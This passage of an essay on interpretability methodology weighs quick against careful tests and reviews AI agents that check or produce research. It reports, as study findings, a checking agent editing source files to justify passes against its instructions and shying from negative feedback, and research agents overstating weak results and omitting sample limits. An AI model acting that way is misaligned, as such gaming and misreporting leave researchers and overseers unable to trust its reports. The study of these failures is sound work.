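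The comparison networks that Méloux and colleagues recommend are also quick to make, as is another comparison they suggest, a random rotation of the activations, which keeps the information in them but scrambles its directions. Most of the time goes into repeating the analysis on each one. For a probe this is still quick, because she only has to train a simple classifier again. For an SAE, she has to train a new SAE on every random network. At twelve hours each, the 20 SAEs she needs for a p-value below 0.05 take ten days on one processor. A single random network can't give her that p-value, but it is often enough to show that her volcano latent is nothing special.

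Tests that intervene on the model also take more compute as the number of components and prompts grows. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them in turn on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 32 interpretability methods compiled for AI agents, with notes on the strengths and failings of each family. Ranking parts of a model by the size of their activations needs no training and no gradients. Gradient methods need only a few backward passes, but they can miss effects that later layers cancel or amplify. Exact interventions can take a lot of compute, so researchers often narrow down the candidates with the faster methods first, which applies the two-step plan within a single experiment.

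If the careful test took one day of the researcher's time instead of five, the threshold would fall from 0.26 to 0.11. She would test about 48 ideas in her 60 days and end with 3.6 right findings and 0.2 false ones. A check may take closer to one day of her time than five when the work is mostly waiting for a computer, provided she has one free. For a group with a single processor and a queue of experiments, ten days of running random SAEs take up ten days that other experiments could have used.

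### Agents that check research

AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, could lower these prices further. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running its code. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works through lists of yes-or-no questions. Some of its agents compare the conclusions with the recorded results and the original plan. Another repeats the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions, and a separate agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5 per cent of the old ones. Another tests whether the finding holds for a different model or for new examples.

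Bai and colleagues tested 30 projects for reproducibility and coherence. In ten, an AI agent had tried to reproduce a known result, such as the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had published the remaining ten. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one test of reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one test of coherence.

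These rates sound worse than they are, because a project failed an item if it failed in any one of three runs, and many failures were crashes that the research agent fixed in its next block of code. On the average checklist item, 75 to 79 per cent of projects passed. But some failures were serious. One research agent reported that its results "strongly" supported its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning it pushed the model slightly towards the wrong answer. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full data gave 0.72. None of the 20 projects by AI agents properly reported uncertainty in their main results, while six of the ten by humans did.

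Bai and colleagues then asked three human experts to check the same projects with the same lists. The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed, mostly reproducibility failures, which take people a long time to check. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for projects by human researchers. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for those by humans. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent.

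The agent's 51 extra problems are not all clear errors. For instance, it agreed with the experts about whether code was redundant on only 30 to 40 per cent of projects, because it flagged copied blocks that they accepted. The experts were the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each project. In early runs the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues noticed that it tended to avoid negative feedback when a question was ambiguous. The 20 problems that only humans found included a figure that a research agent had presented as an average over several tasks when it came from one.

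A person can check in an afternoon whether an interpretability project runs and whether its numbers hold up, and an agent can do much of this in an hour. These checks take much less than five days, but they are a different kind of test. An agent that reruns the volcano experiment will find a mistyped name in the ablation script, but it may not notice that all the passages came from an encyclopaedia. Its test of generality requires the finding to hold on only one new example.

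### Agents that produce findings

Wang and colleagues built Mechanist to do the research as well. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of about 13,000 studies, and another designs and runs the experiments after a brief sanity check. A third looks for errors and tests whether the conclusions survive a change of method, dataset or model. If the conclusions don't hold up, a fourth sends the hypothesis or experiment back for revision, using a review by a model from a different company.

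Wang and colleagues tested how reliably Mechanist runs experiments by giving it the central claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and having it design its own tests. Three human experts scored the work on design, use of data, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83 and 92 per cent in these four categories, about 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code working alone. In one case, Claude Code used a different method from the one the claim required. In another, it fixed the strength of an intervention without trying alternatives, while Mechanist tuned it on separate data.

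Mechanist scored only 67 per cent on the safety papers, which matter most to many people in the field, though Claude Code scored 48. The scores also measure how well the agents worked, not how many of their own new hypotheses are true, so they don't give the base rate that the screening model needs. The gap between the systems shrank when AI models judged the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that human experts are more sensitive to subtle errors in method, which is a reason to be cautious about AI checkers too.

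Agents can run controls routinely. In one study, Mechanist fine-tuned a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe answers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy gave unsafe responses to 48.6 per cent of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 20.3 per cent for the untouched model. As a control, Mechanist trained another copy on safe answers from an ordinary model. That copy gave unsafe responses only 18.3 per cent of the time, so training on safe answers does not by itself cause the problem. But the paper's main text and appendix name different models as the unsafe teacher, which matters because the teacher and the copy start from the same model in the standard version of the experiment.

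The system revises a hypothesis or experiment until the conclusions are robust or the budget runs out, which gives a wrong idea repeated chances to pass. If a wrong idea has a 2 per cent chance of passing the careful test once, it has nearly a 10 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. Lewandowsky and Oberauer mention a similar problem in psychology, where researchers collect more data until the result becomes significant. Mechanist's tests on other models and datasets should reduce the risk, but readers need to know how many attempts came before the one in the paper.

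The break-even threshold depends on how long the quick test takes relative to the careful one, so the effect of agents depends on which test they speed up. Suppose agents cut the quick test from a day to a tenth of a day, while the careful test still takes five days. The researcher can now quick-test 600 ideas in her 60 days, which gives her 48 right findings and 108 false ones. The threshold rises to 0.41, so she has more reason to skip the careful test, and everyone else has ten times as many false findings to deal with. If agents make both tests ten times faster, the threshold stays at 0.26, and the two-step plan gives her about 20 right findings and one false one.

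The evidence from existing systems is mixed. MechEvalAgent makes it much easier to rerun code, and Mechanist does its own verification, but judging whether the measure fits the claim still seems to need a person. If the same model produces and checks the work, the checker may also share the producer's blind spots. Mechanist uses another company's model as a reviewer, which is a sensible precaution, though nobody has shown how much two companies' models differ in the mistakes they overlook.

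### When tolerance should end

People who accept some early error have proposed several points at which to stop accepting it. Under Nanda's rule, a researcher may hold false beliefs while she explores but not once she tests a hypothesis. Following this rule takes very little effort, and it suits the screening model, in which quick findings do no harm until somebody else relies on them. But only the researcher knows which stage she is in, and if Nanda is right about how many papers are useless, many people move to the next stage without noticing.

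A stricter rule would require the careful test before any finding is published. In the screening model, the researcher would need 78 days to test all 15.6 of her quick findings this way, more than the 60 days she spent getting them. Most of the findings would probably interest nobody. This is Lewandowsky and Oberauer's objection to private replication, but the extra work is greater here because the careful test takes five times as long as the quick one.

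In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Michael Lan and colleagues propose that the field write minimal guidelines to catch common mistakes and leave the rest to the researcher. For example, she should run her method on a random model and confirm that the result gets worse, report the cases where her finding fails as well as those where it holds, and check that a feature reappears when she trains the SAE again. An explanation fails the minimum standard if it still holds after she randomises the labels or the weights. Lan and colleagues warn that meeting the guidelines doesn't prove a study sound, and they don't want anyone to rely on the guidelines until researchers have tested and refined them.

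They also answer the objection that the field is too young for standards. They think early guidelines would be imperfect, but that arguing about them would show where researchers disagree, whereas a field that waits may grow too large and varied to organise later. They answer the worry that today's techniques will soon be obsolete by arguing that general approaches such as patching are likely to last, as good programming habits have outlasted many software tools. This is persuasive for checks like the random model, which take little effort and don't depend on a definition of a feature. It's less persuasive for a rule about how small a circuit must be, because researchers may soon stop describing models in terms of circuits.

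A third proposal is to check a finding when somebody is about to build on it, as in public replication. A finding that has passed only the quick test has a 69 per cent chance of being false, and the careful test would catch 98 per cent of the false ones. A colleague who spends five days on the careful test therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of avoiding a false start. The test saves time on average if a false start would take more than seven or eight working days, so anyone planning a three-month project should do it. If only one in ten of the original researcher's findings ever attracts a follower, the field spends about 8 days on checks instead of 78.

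The arrangement works less well when a finding is popular. If forty groups each run the same five-day test, they spend 200 days on work the author could have done in five, and if each group assumes that another has run it, nobody does. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and partial checks that would never make a paper. They cite a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher retested the circuit for the Mary and John sentences with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone planning to build on the circuit could easily miss that comment. Lan and colleagues admit that researchers now get little credit for such work, and that their platform would need active users it doesn't yet have.

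The last proposal concerns results that people use to judge whether a model is safe or fair. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Isabelle Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a model. They imagine a translation system with a neuron that makes it translate "the doctor" into a masculine phrase in Spanish. In the training examples, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. An investigator can't tell from these whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. She has to try sentences that include one but not the other, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. She can leave the question open while she is exploring, but a regulator checking the system for bias needs the answer.

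If tolerance ended only at this point, the audit would often come too late. The result may by then rest on a chain of earlier findings, any of which could be wrong, and the auditor would have to test them all. Lan and colleagues' hypothetical audit of a medical study shows how much work even one finding takes. A hospital uses a model to flag patients who may be having a heart attack, and researchers have used patching to identify the parts of the model that do this. The auditors fix the model version, seeds and code and read the prompts. They then confirm that the altered prompts reduce the model's accuracy and rerun the main experiments with new seeds on new examples, and everything holds up.

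The auditors then check how the researchers measured each part's importance, which was only by how much it raised the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "not urgent", several parts that had looked important have almost no effect, or the opposite one. The study had replicated, but its central claim was wrong, so the auditors send it back to be redone with a measure fixed in advance. The researchers could have made the same comparison from outputs they already had, before anyone at the hospital had heard of the result.
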